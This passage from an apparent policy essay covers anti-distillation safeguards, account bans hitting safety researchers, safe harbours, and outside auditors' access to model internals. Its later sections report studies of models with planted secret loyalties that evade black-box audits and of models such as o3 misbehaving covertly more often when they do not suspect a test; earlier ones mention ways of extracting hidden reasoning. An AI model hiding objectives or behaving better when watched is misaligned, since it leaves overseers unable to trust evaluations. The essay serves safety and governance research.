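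The amount of further training probably matters too. Javaheri and colleagues list an August evaluation by Anthropic among the tests that stopped after distillation. If the tests behind Anthropic's October figures also stopped there, adding reinforcement learning might narrow the gap. OpenAI did use some reinforcement learning, but a rival laboratory could use far more. Neither 许 nor O'Shei mentions expanding the summaries before training, an extra step by the copier that made summaries so useful in the Oxford-led experiments of Javaheri and colleagues.

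OpenAI's other figures measure how often traces are extracted, not what students learn from them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) says the drop in successful extractions from 54 to 0.2 per cent is an average over the company's internal tests, so one method could still work much more often than average. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an AI-generated news item, also reports a fall from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent for reasoning about the current request, in tests with six attacking models.

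Even at a rate of 0.2 per cent, a million attempts would produce 2,000 traces, and researchers have fine-tuned capable models on only 1,000 examples. But a million attempts would be hard to hide, and copying a particular skill might take many more than 2,000 traces.

Anthropic's estimate of a 90 to 99 per cent cut in the reasoning tokens that distillers extract (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026) comes from real use, but it has a similar limit. It is good evidence that the new measures hinder distillers, at least for now. But we can't infer from it how much worse their models will be, because distillers who can't get full traces can fall back on summaries.

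How much the public gains from hiding traces therefore depends on how much worse a student model performs when trained on summaries instead of full traces. If Anthropic's result holds for rival laboratories, hiding traces makes their models somewhat worse at programming. That could benefit hackers' targets, since programming skill also helps with breaking into computers. If the results of Javaheri and colleagues hold for large models, hiding traces barely hinders copiers but still deprives customers of the best record of what an agent was doing.

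Developers could also withhold summaries, but customers would then see none of the reasoning, and copiers would still have the answers. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that companies can withhold much more. A researcher who asks for a proof needs every step, so removing some would hurt her as much as it would hurt a copier, and she could switch to a competitor whose model gave the full proof. They see more promise in withholding answers only in dangerous fields, as Claude Fable 5's safeguards against hacking requests did when they spoiled Zhipu's results. This wouldn't affect most customers, but computer security professionals would lose answers they need.

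The companies could measure how much protection they get in exchange for the public's loss by training two large student models, one on full traces and one on expanded summaries, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. Publishing the scores from before and after the reinforcement learning would show whether the gap between the two lasts. Outsiders can't easily run this test on the newest closed models because they can no longer obtain the full traces.

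## Screening customers and forbidding probing

A developer can try to keep its model's answers from people who would use them to copy the model. It forbids copying in its terms of service, checks who its customers are, blocks suspicious requests and closes accounts. Libon and colleagues treat such measures as limits on the number of queries a copier can make. Most customers never notice these measures, which is an advantage over altering the model's answers. But a developer sometimes mistakes honest customers for copiers. Safety researchers are especially at risk because they also send thousands of similar prompts and ask models to explain their reasoning.

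### From the terms of service to a ban

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from reverse engineering their models (working out how they are built by studying them from outside) or training competing models on their outputs. In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* that OpenAI was about to tighten its rules. The new usage policies, due on 20 November, restrict the training of substitute models and require companies that resell access to get OpenAI's approval.

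Read literally, such rules forbid some useful research. Carlini and colleagues reverse engineered OpenAI's models to work out their width, though they asked OpenAI first. Finlayson and colleagues use the same kind of measurement to detect when a provider has changed its model. A student who trains a small model on Claude's answers, to see whether it picks up Claude's biases, might also break the rule on competing models, even though the small model would not compete with Claude commercially. A company can overlook such cases, but the researcher has to trust it to do so.

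To enforce its rules, a developer needs to know who is using the model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories it accuses went through resellers, and one reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In February 2026 Anthropic announced stricter checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers exploited these routes most often. A group at a large university can easily prove who it is, but a freelance security researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. A safety researcher in Beijing can't buy access from Anthropic.

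The developer also searches its traffic for attempts to copy its model. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, according to 许. It has stopped people who asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write the reasoning between particular tags. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a related two-stage system. A fast classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The fast classifier doesn't refuse requests, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying customers. If it flagged 5 per cent of honest requests, and the slower classifier wrongly confirmed 2 per cent of those, the system would block only 0.1 per cent of honest requests (0.05 × 0.02).

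Developers further penalise people who keep trying. Anthropic imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. Since 24 September 2026 it has resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. 新智元, another Chinese technology outlet, reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI closes whole networks of linked accounts, thousands or tens of thousands in a week.

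### How many blocks are right

Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its extraction classifier below 0.1 per cent, meaning that it blocks fewer than one in every 1,000 requests that are not attempts at extraction. The probability that a blocked request is an attempt at extraction also depends on how common such attempts are, so a low false-positive rate alone does not mean that this probability is high.

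As an invented example, suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are attempts at extraction. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of the attempts, or 900. It also wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,000 requests, or about 10,000. Only 900 of the roughly 10,900 blocks are correct, or about 8 per cent. The table shows how the result changes if the classifier makes fewer mistakes or extraction is more common.

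| Attempts in 10 million requests | False-positive rate | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

Anthropic attributes tens of millions of exchanges to Chinese laboratories, so extraction may be more common than in the first row. But not all of those exchanges were attempts to get at hidden reasoning. To work out the real share, an outsider would also need to know how many requests Anthropic receives and how many attempts its classifier misses.

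For most people, one wrong block in 1,000 requests is a minor nuisance. A bookkeeper whose question about a formula sets off the classifier can reword it and carry on, but she has more reason to object if she also has to pay for the blocked request. In the first row of the table, honest customers would pay for about 92 per cent of all blocked requests. Anthropic's condition for charging doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the false-positive rate, not the share of blocks that are correct. 许 reports that the company acknowledges the effect on legitimate users. The company could reduce that effect by charging only after an account's third or fourth block, which would still make persistent extraction expensive.

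许 adds that the extraction classifier's false-positive rate is close to that of Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. But wrongly blocking a virologist is easier to justify, because the same safeguard might prevent a great many deaths. Blocking extraction helps the public only if the copied model would be dangerous and the copier couldn't get what it needed elsewhere.

A classifier can also have a low overall false-positive rate but a high one for a small group. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from researchers who study how Claude reasons, and the classifier wrongly blocks half of their requests but nobody else's. Its overall false-positive rate would be 0.05 per cent, well within Anthropic's limit, even though the researchers could hardly work. Anthropic could rule this out by testing the classifier on a sample of real safety experiments and publishing that result separately.

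### Judging whole accounts

A developer makes fewer mistakes if it looks at everything an account has sent. Suppose the 10 million requests in the example come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and ten of these accounts are copiers that make all 1,000 extraction attempts. The classifier flags about 90 requests from each copier. An honest account usually has no flags, and if errors occur at random, the chance that it has three or more is about 0.015 per cent. A developer that bans every account with at least three flags would therefore catch all ten copiers and ban about 15 honest customers. About 40 per cent of its bans would be correct, compared with 8 per cent of blocked requests. If it required five flags, it would still catch all ten copiers and almost certainly ban no honest customers.

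In practice, errors cluster in certain accounts. The bookkeeper's one odd request is outweighed by her ordinary ones, but a researcher may send much the same odd request 100 times. If the classifier misreads it half the time, the researcher gets 50 flags and loses her account. Judging whole accounts is therefore better for most customers but worse for researchers whose work looks suspicious throughout, and a ban harms them more than a few blocked requests would.

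Copiers can avoid a threshold by spreading their attempts across many accounts. If they used 1,000 accounts and made one attempt from each, no account would reach three flags. The developer therefore has to look for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, according to Anthropic's February post. But the members of a research group may also share a payment card and a set of prompts, and start their experiments at the same time. If the developer mistakes one member for a copier, the whole group may lose access.

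Outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular ban was right. On 8 November 2026, many people complained on social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts. 机器之心 found that the complaints came mainly from people who had resold or shared access, but also from holders of verified student accounts. Some said they had used the service only for themselves. A few days earlier, OpenAI had begun to limit how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card, and some users suspected a connection. OpenAI had not explained the closures when 机器之心 published its article, so the causes are unknown. Users normally appeal through a link in the email announcing the ban, but some of these users said they had received no email.

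### Why safety research looks like copying

A researcher who wants to know whether a model recommends weaker pain relief to women than to men might write one letter describing a patient, make 10,000 versions that differ only in name, sex and age, and ask for the full reasoning behind each answer. She needs many versions because a difference between two single answers could be chance. Anthropic recognised the distillation campaigns by the same kind of volume and repetition.

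Other researchers send odd inputs, such as strings of nonsense or a forbidden question in a rare language, because safeguards often fail on text their designers didn't expect. They may also avoid saying that they are running a test, in case the model behaves better when it detects one. Both practices make their accounts look more suspicious.

Some research is itself extraction. Panfilov and colleagues had to recover hidden reasoning from Claude and other models to discover that published logs contained people's passwords. Anthropic's classifier is meant to block such attempts, whatever their motive. The amount of data doesn't reliably indicate motive, since the team decoded more than 300,000 blocks. They differed from a distiller in reporting the leak to the companies, but a classifier can't detect that when the request arrives.

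The best-documented recent bans come from rules against hacking, not copying, but they show how a safeguard can misjudge a researcher. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse". Two days earlier, he had published a description of how he took apart and reverse engineered his own Samsung television. OpenAI restored the account, which held about $500 in credit, after 11 days and apologised for the mistake, as 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) recounts. An OpenAI researcher known as roon had meanwhile said that such blocks were mostly accidental, because the boundary was hard to draw, and that the company had never forbidden reverse engineering with its coding tool Codex.

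Other people had similar trouble. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which draws on a report by 404 Media, dates the first complaints about Codex bans to 12 October. Claude Code users said it refused to decompile programs (turn them back into readable code), but they described no bans. Some researchers who check what devices send to their manufacturers are now switching to open-weight models they run themselves. That works for them because they only need a capable tool, but a researcher who studies Claude itself can't replace it with another model.

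A company may also ban someone for less innocent reasons. Marcus and Southen reported in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024) that the image service Midjourney banned Southen after he published evidence that it could produce near copies of film stills. When he opened a new account and published more, Midjourney banned him again. Southen could not have continued the study without a new account, although Midjourney might answer that he was evading a ban.

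*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers fear account suspension or legal action for testing models and for publishing what they find. Nobody can count the studies that researchers never began because they feared losing their accounts. Three US security agencies have since advised developers to alter their models' responses when they suspect malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet. Researchers might not notice altered responses, though they would notice a ban.

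### Reading customers' traffic to find copiers

How developers look for anyone copying their models affects every user, because the search covers users' conversations too. In February, Anthropic said it had used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the laboratory. It later found personal data in traffic from Chinese companies' own customers, which shows how much an investigation can also reveal about people who did nothing wrong.

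Anthropic shares technical indicators from its investigations with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, as the US agencies recommend. Sharing helps stop a distiller who moves to another company. But if the first company is mistaken, an innocent researcher could lose access to several models at once without knowing where the suspicion came from.

Developers also look for other kinds of misuse, and Anthropic has disclosed more about how it does this. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. Claude states whether the request may be harmful and what kind of harm it involves, gives a priority score for human review and explains its assessment in one sentence. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier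 labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Since June, Anthropic has also used it to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

At that rate, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false flags. Staff could not read them all, so the priority score helps determine whose conversations they open. This could be good for privacy, since software does most of the sorting and people read less. But the system also writes a short judgement of what the customer was doing, which may be wrong. For example, it might write a note about poisoning when a pharmacist asks about fatal doses.

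A developer can limit the harm to customers' privacy by quickly deleting assessments of harmless conversations, recording which employees open a conversation, and sharing account details with other companies instead of the text of conversations. But it has to keep some records, because a copier who spreads a campaign over two months is hard to notice if the developer deletes everything after a week. Protecting customers' privacy better therefore makes copying somewhat easier to hide.

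### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to take legal action against people who test a company's models in good faith and follow established practices for reporting security flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to close those people's accounts for this testing.

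Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that a company not be the only judge of good faith. When they wrote, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision to their "sole discretion". A researcher therefore depended on the goodwill of a company that her findings might embarrass. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide who counts as a safety researcher.

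Copiers would apply too, just as they have exploited educational accounts and security research programmes. If a safe harbour switched off the safeguards for anyone with a university address, distillers would soon obtain one. A limit on volume would help, since the study of pain relief needs only 10,000 exchanges and the largest distillers collect millions. But a copier could still use a modest allowance, because a small set of good examples can be enough for fine-tuning. The outside body would therefore have to check both who applicants were and what they did with the answers.

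A safe harbour would also bind only the company that offered it. If a researcher got Midjourney's image model to reproduce a film still, Midjourney could promise not to sue her, but that promise would not stop the film studio from suing.

Permission to test is of little use if nobody acts on the results. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws. It has three parts: a standard form for reports, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a way to pass reports on to everyone a flaw affects. The leak of encrypted reasoning shows why the last part matters, since it affected three companies and still worked more than a month after Green's warning. A coordinating body could have asked each company for an answer and warned people not to publish their logs, though it couldn't have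 forced the companies to fix the flaw.

OpenAI and Anthropic already run programmes that give some researchers free API credits. The credits help pay for experiments but don't help a researcher who is wrongly banned. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that such programmes were underfunded, reached too narrow a range of people and were not independent of the companies' interests.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for the flaws they find, but can also forbid them from disclosing those flaws. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to sign an agreement to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential. Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, since anyone who read it could use it, but the argument for keeping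 the flaw's existence secret is much weaker once OpenAI has fixed it. Security researchers often give a software company a fixed period, such as 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. A bounty could set a similar deadline and still keep the dangerous answers confidential.

### Copyright law and the Volkswagen case

Some researchers have sought legal protection instead of relying on companies' promises. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The government considers temporary exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems, including whether a model could be made to produce biased or sexually explicit material.

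Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that NTIA, the federal agency that advises on telecommunications policy, supported the researchers and favoured an exemption similar to the existing one for security research. But Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption, and the final rule followed her advice. She accepted that the subject was important, but thought the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their online platforms, which she considered a matter for legislators or another agency. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes a statement from her colleague Suzy Wilson, who stressed that the decision was not a judgement on the research itself.

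Perlmutter's reasoning is largely convincing. An exemption would have protected researchers against one kind of copyright claim, and might have reassured those who were unsure whether a jailbreak counts as bypassing a digital lock. It would not have stopped OpenAI from closing log4j's account or enforcing its terms of service. The next exemptions are due in October 2027, on the three-year schedule, but an exemption won through a new petition would have the same limit.

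The same law mattered more for cars, because a car's owner has a copy of its software. In the 2015 round, researchers and repairers asked for permission to inspect and modify that software. Car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) objected. In a letter of 17 July 2015, the EPA warned that owners might modify their engines' software to get more power and increase pollution as a result.

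Two months later, the EPA accused Volkswagen itself of cheating with such software. Its notice of violation of 18 September 2015 describes a program in about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States. The program used signals such as steering wheel position and speed to recognise an official emissions test. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

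Outsiders had found the first evidence without reading any code. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in several diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and published the results in 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the truth only when regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. The road tests had shown the emissions were too high, but they couldn't prove why. Contag and colleagues later analysed the engine software in *How They Did It* (2017). They identified how Volkswagen's program worked and found a different one in cars from Fiat Chrysler.

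In October 2015, the Librarian of Congress granted exemptions for good-faith security research on cars and for repair and lawful modification, most of which took effect a year later. The exemptions let people inspect the software, but the modifications the EPA had feared, which would break pollution laws, remained illegal. AI companies could similarly allow customers to probe a model for flaws while still forbidding them to train a competitor on its answers.

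Volkswagen's program worked because it detected when someone was testing the car. An AI company that makes every researcher register could also identify which requests came from a test and give those accounts a better model or stricter safeguards than other customers get. Registration is still useful for researchers who need extra access or protection from a ban. But some testing has to come from ordinary accounts that the company can't identify, much as the West Virginia team drove on ordinary roads. A safe harbour would have to cover these testers too, for example by letting them show their research plan to an independent body after a ban and get their accounts back.

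## What outside auditors miss without access to the inside

An auditor who tests an AI model through an ordinary account is much like the researchers who road-tested Volkswagen's cars. The auditor can count the model's bad answers but can't look inside it for the cause. If the model behaves well in every test, the auditor won't know that anything is wrong. How much the public loses when a developer withholds activations and other internals depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

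### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and colleagues define three access levels for external evaluators. Each level covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have.

| Level | What evaluators get | What they can do with it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
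| AL1, black-box | Access before release, with reasoning traces, a helpful-only version and safety classifiers they can switch off; the system prompt; at least 20 business days | Find obvious weaknesses and tell a refusal from a lack of ability | Little of the design, though a dishonest evaluator could misuse the helpful-only version |
| AL2, grey-box | Also log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, fine-tuning on their own data and the classifiers' responses | Measure abilities more precisely, bring out behaviour that safety training suppresses and stress-test safeguards | Design details such as the model's width, and ways round the safeguards |
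| AL3, white-box | Also activations, gradients, the classifiers themselves, a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports; more than 20 business days | Search the model's internals for hidden behaviour and check the developer's own results | Training methods and data, and possibly some of the weights |

AL1 already gives an evaluator much more than a customer gets. If a commercial model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, a customer can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. An evaluator can ask the helpful-only version the same question, and the developer doesn't have to reveal any activations.

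The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods, but accept that others may read it differently. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for big jumps in ability, when the release decision depends on the results. They think companies could offer AL2 today.

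Evaluators have often had less time than AL1 allows. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for AL3 comes mostly from open-weight models and developers' own tests.

### The argument over black-box audits

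Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to see inside a model. According to a summary of the same title by Apollo Research (2024), one of the organisations involved, auditors who study only a system's behaviour rarely gain a general understanding of it, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Their results can also be unreliable, and a bad answer gives them few clues about how to prevent another.

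White-box access makes the search for failures faster. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any wording will get a model to reveal a customer's password. From outside, they have to try one wording after another. With access to gradients, they can calculate which change to the text would bring the model closest to revealing it. With access to activations, they can also alter the model's internal state and see whether it reveals the password, without first finding a sentence that produces that state.

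Casper and colleagues also hoped that inside access would give stronger assurance. One model might recommend the right dose of a drug because it used the patient's weight, and another because the test question resembled one in its training data. Both would pass the test, but only the first would be safe with a new patient. An auditor who understood how each model reached its answer could tell them apart.

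In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur argued that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access gives the auditor concrete evidence about the system and results that reflect how it would behave in practice. The same test works on any model, however it was built, and carries less risk for the developer than deeper access. Their argument is compatible with Casper's, since the minimum may still be too little, but it leaves open which audits need more access.

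### Searching for a hidden objective

Access to a model's internals should help auditors most when the model is hiding something. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which one group trained a model to pursue an objective it would not reveal, and other teams tried to identify the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the team with only an API did not.

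Researchers can recover hidden objectives with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. But the successful auditors had the training data as well as the weights, so the result doesn't show how much they would have found with the weights alone.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave auditors a harder problem. They fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes to serve one person's interests in harmful ways when users held certain views, and to behave like ordinary assistants otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to bring it out, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations where it should have stayed hidden.

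The researchers then tried five black-box techniques, such as asking the model about its loyalties or writing the start of a confession for it to continue. They varied how much the auditor knew:

- Auditors who knew only that models can have hidden objectives or loyalties detected nothing.
- Auditors who also knew the circumstances that brought out the loyalty still detected nothing.
- Auditors who knew whom the model served, but not the circumstances, got it to give itself away in up to 17 per cent of responses. Most combinations of technique and model still produced nothing.

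In the first two cases, the researchers collected more than 3,000 responses from seven versions of the model, and none revealed the loyalty. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones either.

A detection rate of 17 per cent can be useful if the auditor makes repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, ten would expose the loyalty about 84 per cent of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰). The main difficulty is knowing whom to ask about. An auditor with 1,000 possible beneficiaries and 100 possible circumstances has 100,000 combinations to test. Holding 20 conversations for each, the number Lamerton and Roger used for each Petri test, would mean 2 million conversations. An auditor with good reason to suspect someone in particular, such as the company's owner, could manage with far fewer.

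The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations into ordinary ones and asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random samples for signs of trouble. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were planted. When the share was one in 32, one of the three samples with the highest rating was planted. The monitor missed many planted conversations, but finding even one is enough to start an investigation, and that conversation may include the name of the person the model serves.

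Charnock and colleagues had suggested that hidden triggers would be very hard to find from outside, even for evaluators with the full training data. In Lamerton and Roger's study, the training data provided the most useful clue, though they acknowledge that an attacker could disguise it better. They tested no white-box methods, but earlier research found that simple probes could detect a different kind of planted behaviour. Their study therefore shows that a model's outputs can conceal a loyalty, but doesn't establish whether examining its activations would have exposed it.

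Opening the training data to auditors poses different risks to a developer than opening the model does. Nobody can run a dataset as a chatbot, but competitors might learn how the company selects its data, and publishers might find their books in it.

### Three tasks, with different amounts of access

Goyal and colleagues used their small neural-network auditors to measure what each kind of access adds. The auditors differed in their access to the audited model, the amount of data they had, and their size, which served as a measure of computing power. Those with the least access had only the model's output. Others also had its logits or log-probabilities, and those with more access also had its hidden layers (the layers between input and output, which produce the activations), starting with those nearest the output.

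| Task | Models audited | Data | Size of the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

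Access made little difference on the first task. With a reasonably large auditor, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. Suppose a lender's model approves 62 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women. An auditor who submits 50 applications from each group will typically misjudge the 7-point gap by about 10 points through chance. With 5,000 from each, the typical error falls to about 1 point. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's decisions, so the auditor needs many decisions but doesn't need the activations behind them.

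The result was the opposite for detecting manipulated answers. Imagine the lender's model rejects Ana, and the lender wants to hide this from the auditor. It gives the auditor the model's answer for Ben instead, a similar applicant whom the model approved about as confidently as it rejected Ana. Goyal and colleagues measured success with a score called AUROC, which here is the probability that the auditor finds a random manipulated answer more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

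Auditors who saw only the decision scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. Seeing the logit added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still held details of Ben's application that later layers had lost. The average score with full access was only about 0.7, though this includes auditors trained on a single query per model. More queries improved scores, up to about 100 per model.

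A careless lender would be easier to catch. When the researchers chose the substitute applicant without matching the model's confidence, the logit alone was enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly. If the model is open to the public, the auditor can also submit Ana's application through an ordinary account and compare the results. Access to the model's internals matters more when the auditor can get answers only through the company, as might happen with a lender's private scoring model.

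In the third task, large language models answered whether simple statements, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", were true. Some had instructions to lie. The auditor saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions. Access to a hidden layer again made the biggest difference. With 3,000 transcripts, the first layer raised the average score from 0.904 to 0.981, and five more raised it only to 0.993.

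A person with an encyclopedia could have caught the lie about Bishkek without seeing the model's activations. These small auditors lacked that general knowledge, and Goyal and colleagues point out that other methods might do better with the same resources. The scores are useful for comparing kinds of access, but they aren't an upper limit on what a skilled human could find.

### The exchange rate between access and data

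If a developer refuses one kind of access, an auditor may be able to compensate with more data. Goyal and colleagues call the amount of extra data needed an exchange rate. They draw curves connecting the combinations of access, data and computing power that give equally good audits. The table shows average lie-detection scores across the four language models with the largest auditor.

| Transcripts | Reply text only | With log-probabilities | With one hidden layer too |
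|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.924 |
| 180 | 0.741 | 0.779 | 0.944 |
| 300 | 0.774 | 0.810 | 0.953 |
| 560 | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.965 |
| 1,000 | 0.829 | 0.871 | 0.974 |
| 1,800 | 0.850 | 0.891 | 0.978 |
| 3,000 | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.981 |

To reach a score of about 0.81, an auditor needs 300 transcripts with log-probabilities, or nearly twice as many (560) with the text alone. To reach about 0.85, the auditor needs 560 with log-probabilities, or more than three times as many (1,800) with the text alone. A company that wants to withhold log-probabilities could offer extra transcripts instead, provided someone has labelled which replies are lies.

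For one model, more data could not make up for a lack of access to a hidden layer. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.924, while another with 3,000 transcripts and log-probabilities scored 0.904. For Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layer, so a rule based on tests of one model might demand too much or too little access to another.

The auditors saw only a summary of the hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues averaged its activations over the whole reply and condensed them from several thousand numbers to 256. A developer could offer a similar summary of one layer and keep the rest private. The rank calculation that revealed the width of OpenAI's models would then yield at most 256 independent directions, however wide the model was. The summaries might still help someone train a student model, but they would reveal much less than AL3 does.

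However, when the researchers tested the same auditors on kinds of lies they had not trained on, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where the model lied by picking the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, auditors of Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data usually made auditors with hidden layers slightly worse at spotting new kinds of lies, perhaps because they had learned the peculiarities of the old ones. An auditor with full access could miss a loyalty that nobody has seen before for the same reason.

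### Models that recognise a test

In all three tasks, the audited models behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing them, but recent language models may not. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that a model that can recognise a test might behave well during it and differently with customers. Black-box tests would then produce reassuring results when the model was most deceptive.

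Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3 model to see whether it behaved better when it considered whether it was in a test. When they removed passages in which o3 did so, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. A report on o3's ordinary test results would therefore have made it look safer than it was.

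This experiment required rewriting the model's reasoning, which customers can't do, but it didn't require access to activations. A developer could let evaluators edit reasoning traces and still keep the hidden layers private. The argument for sharing activations is stronger when the model doesn't write down its suspicion. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview mentioned being in a test 0.8 per cent of the time. Using probes and a tool that turns activations into words, it found unwritten signs of the same suspicion 6.5 per cent of the time. Someone who read only the traces would have missed most of these cases.

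In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic also suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common. This is stronger evidence than a probe's reading because it shows that the signals affected what the models did.

Apollo Research wants external evaluators to have the same tools as the developer's own staff, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need them. It also wants evaluators to get a model's activations by default whenever the model could reasonably be suspected of recognising tests or underperforming on purpose. Apollo Research tests models for the leading companies, so it would use this access itself. But the evidence from Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, which gains nothing commercially by showing that its own tests might be misleading.

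Evaluators could also make their tests harder to recognise. A test based on a real customer's unfinished work and sent through an ordinary account gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented puzzle does. This works well for common tasks such as summarising insurance claims, but less well for rare situations, such as an agent finding a chance to copy its own weights. Evaluators usually have to stage those situations, and the model is more likely to notice the staging as it becomes more elaborate.

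### How far auditors can trust the tools

Access to activations is useful only if auditors can interpret them. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full explanation of how neural networks produce their behaviour, by splitting them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team had shifted to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

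The team has had more success translating activations into text, and Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor its working models. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at DeepMind, describes the team's move away from trying to reverse engineer whole models.

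These admissions weaken the most ambitious part of the 2024 argument. An auditor would need a nearly complete account of a model's mechanisms to be confident that it does the right thing for the right reason. Developers have complete access to their own models and still don't have such an account. An outside auditor with three weeks and access to the same activations is unlikely to do better. A law that required AL3 and treated a clean result as proof of safety would give the public false confidence.

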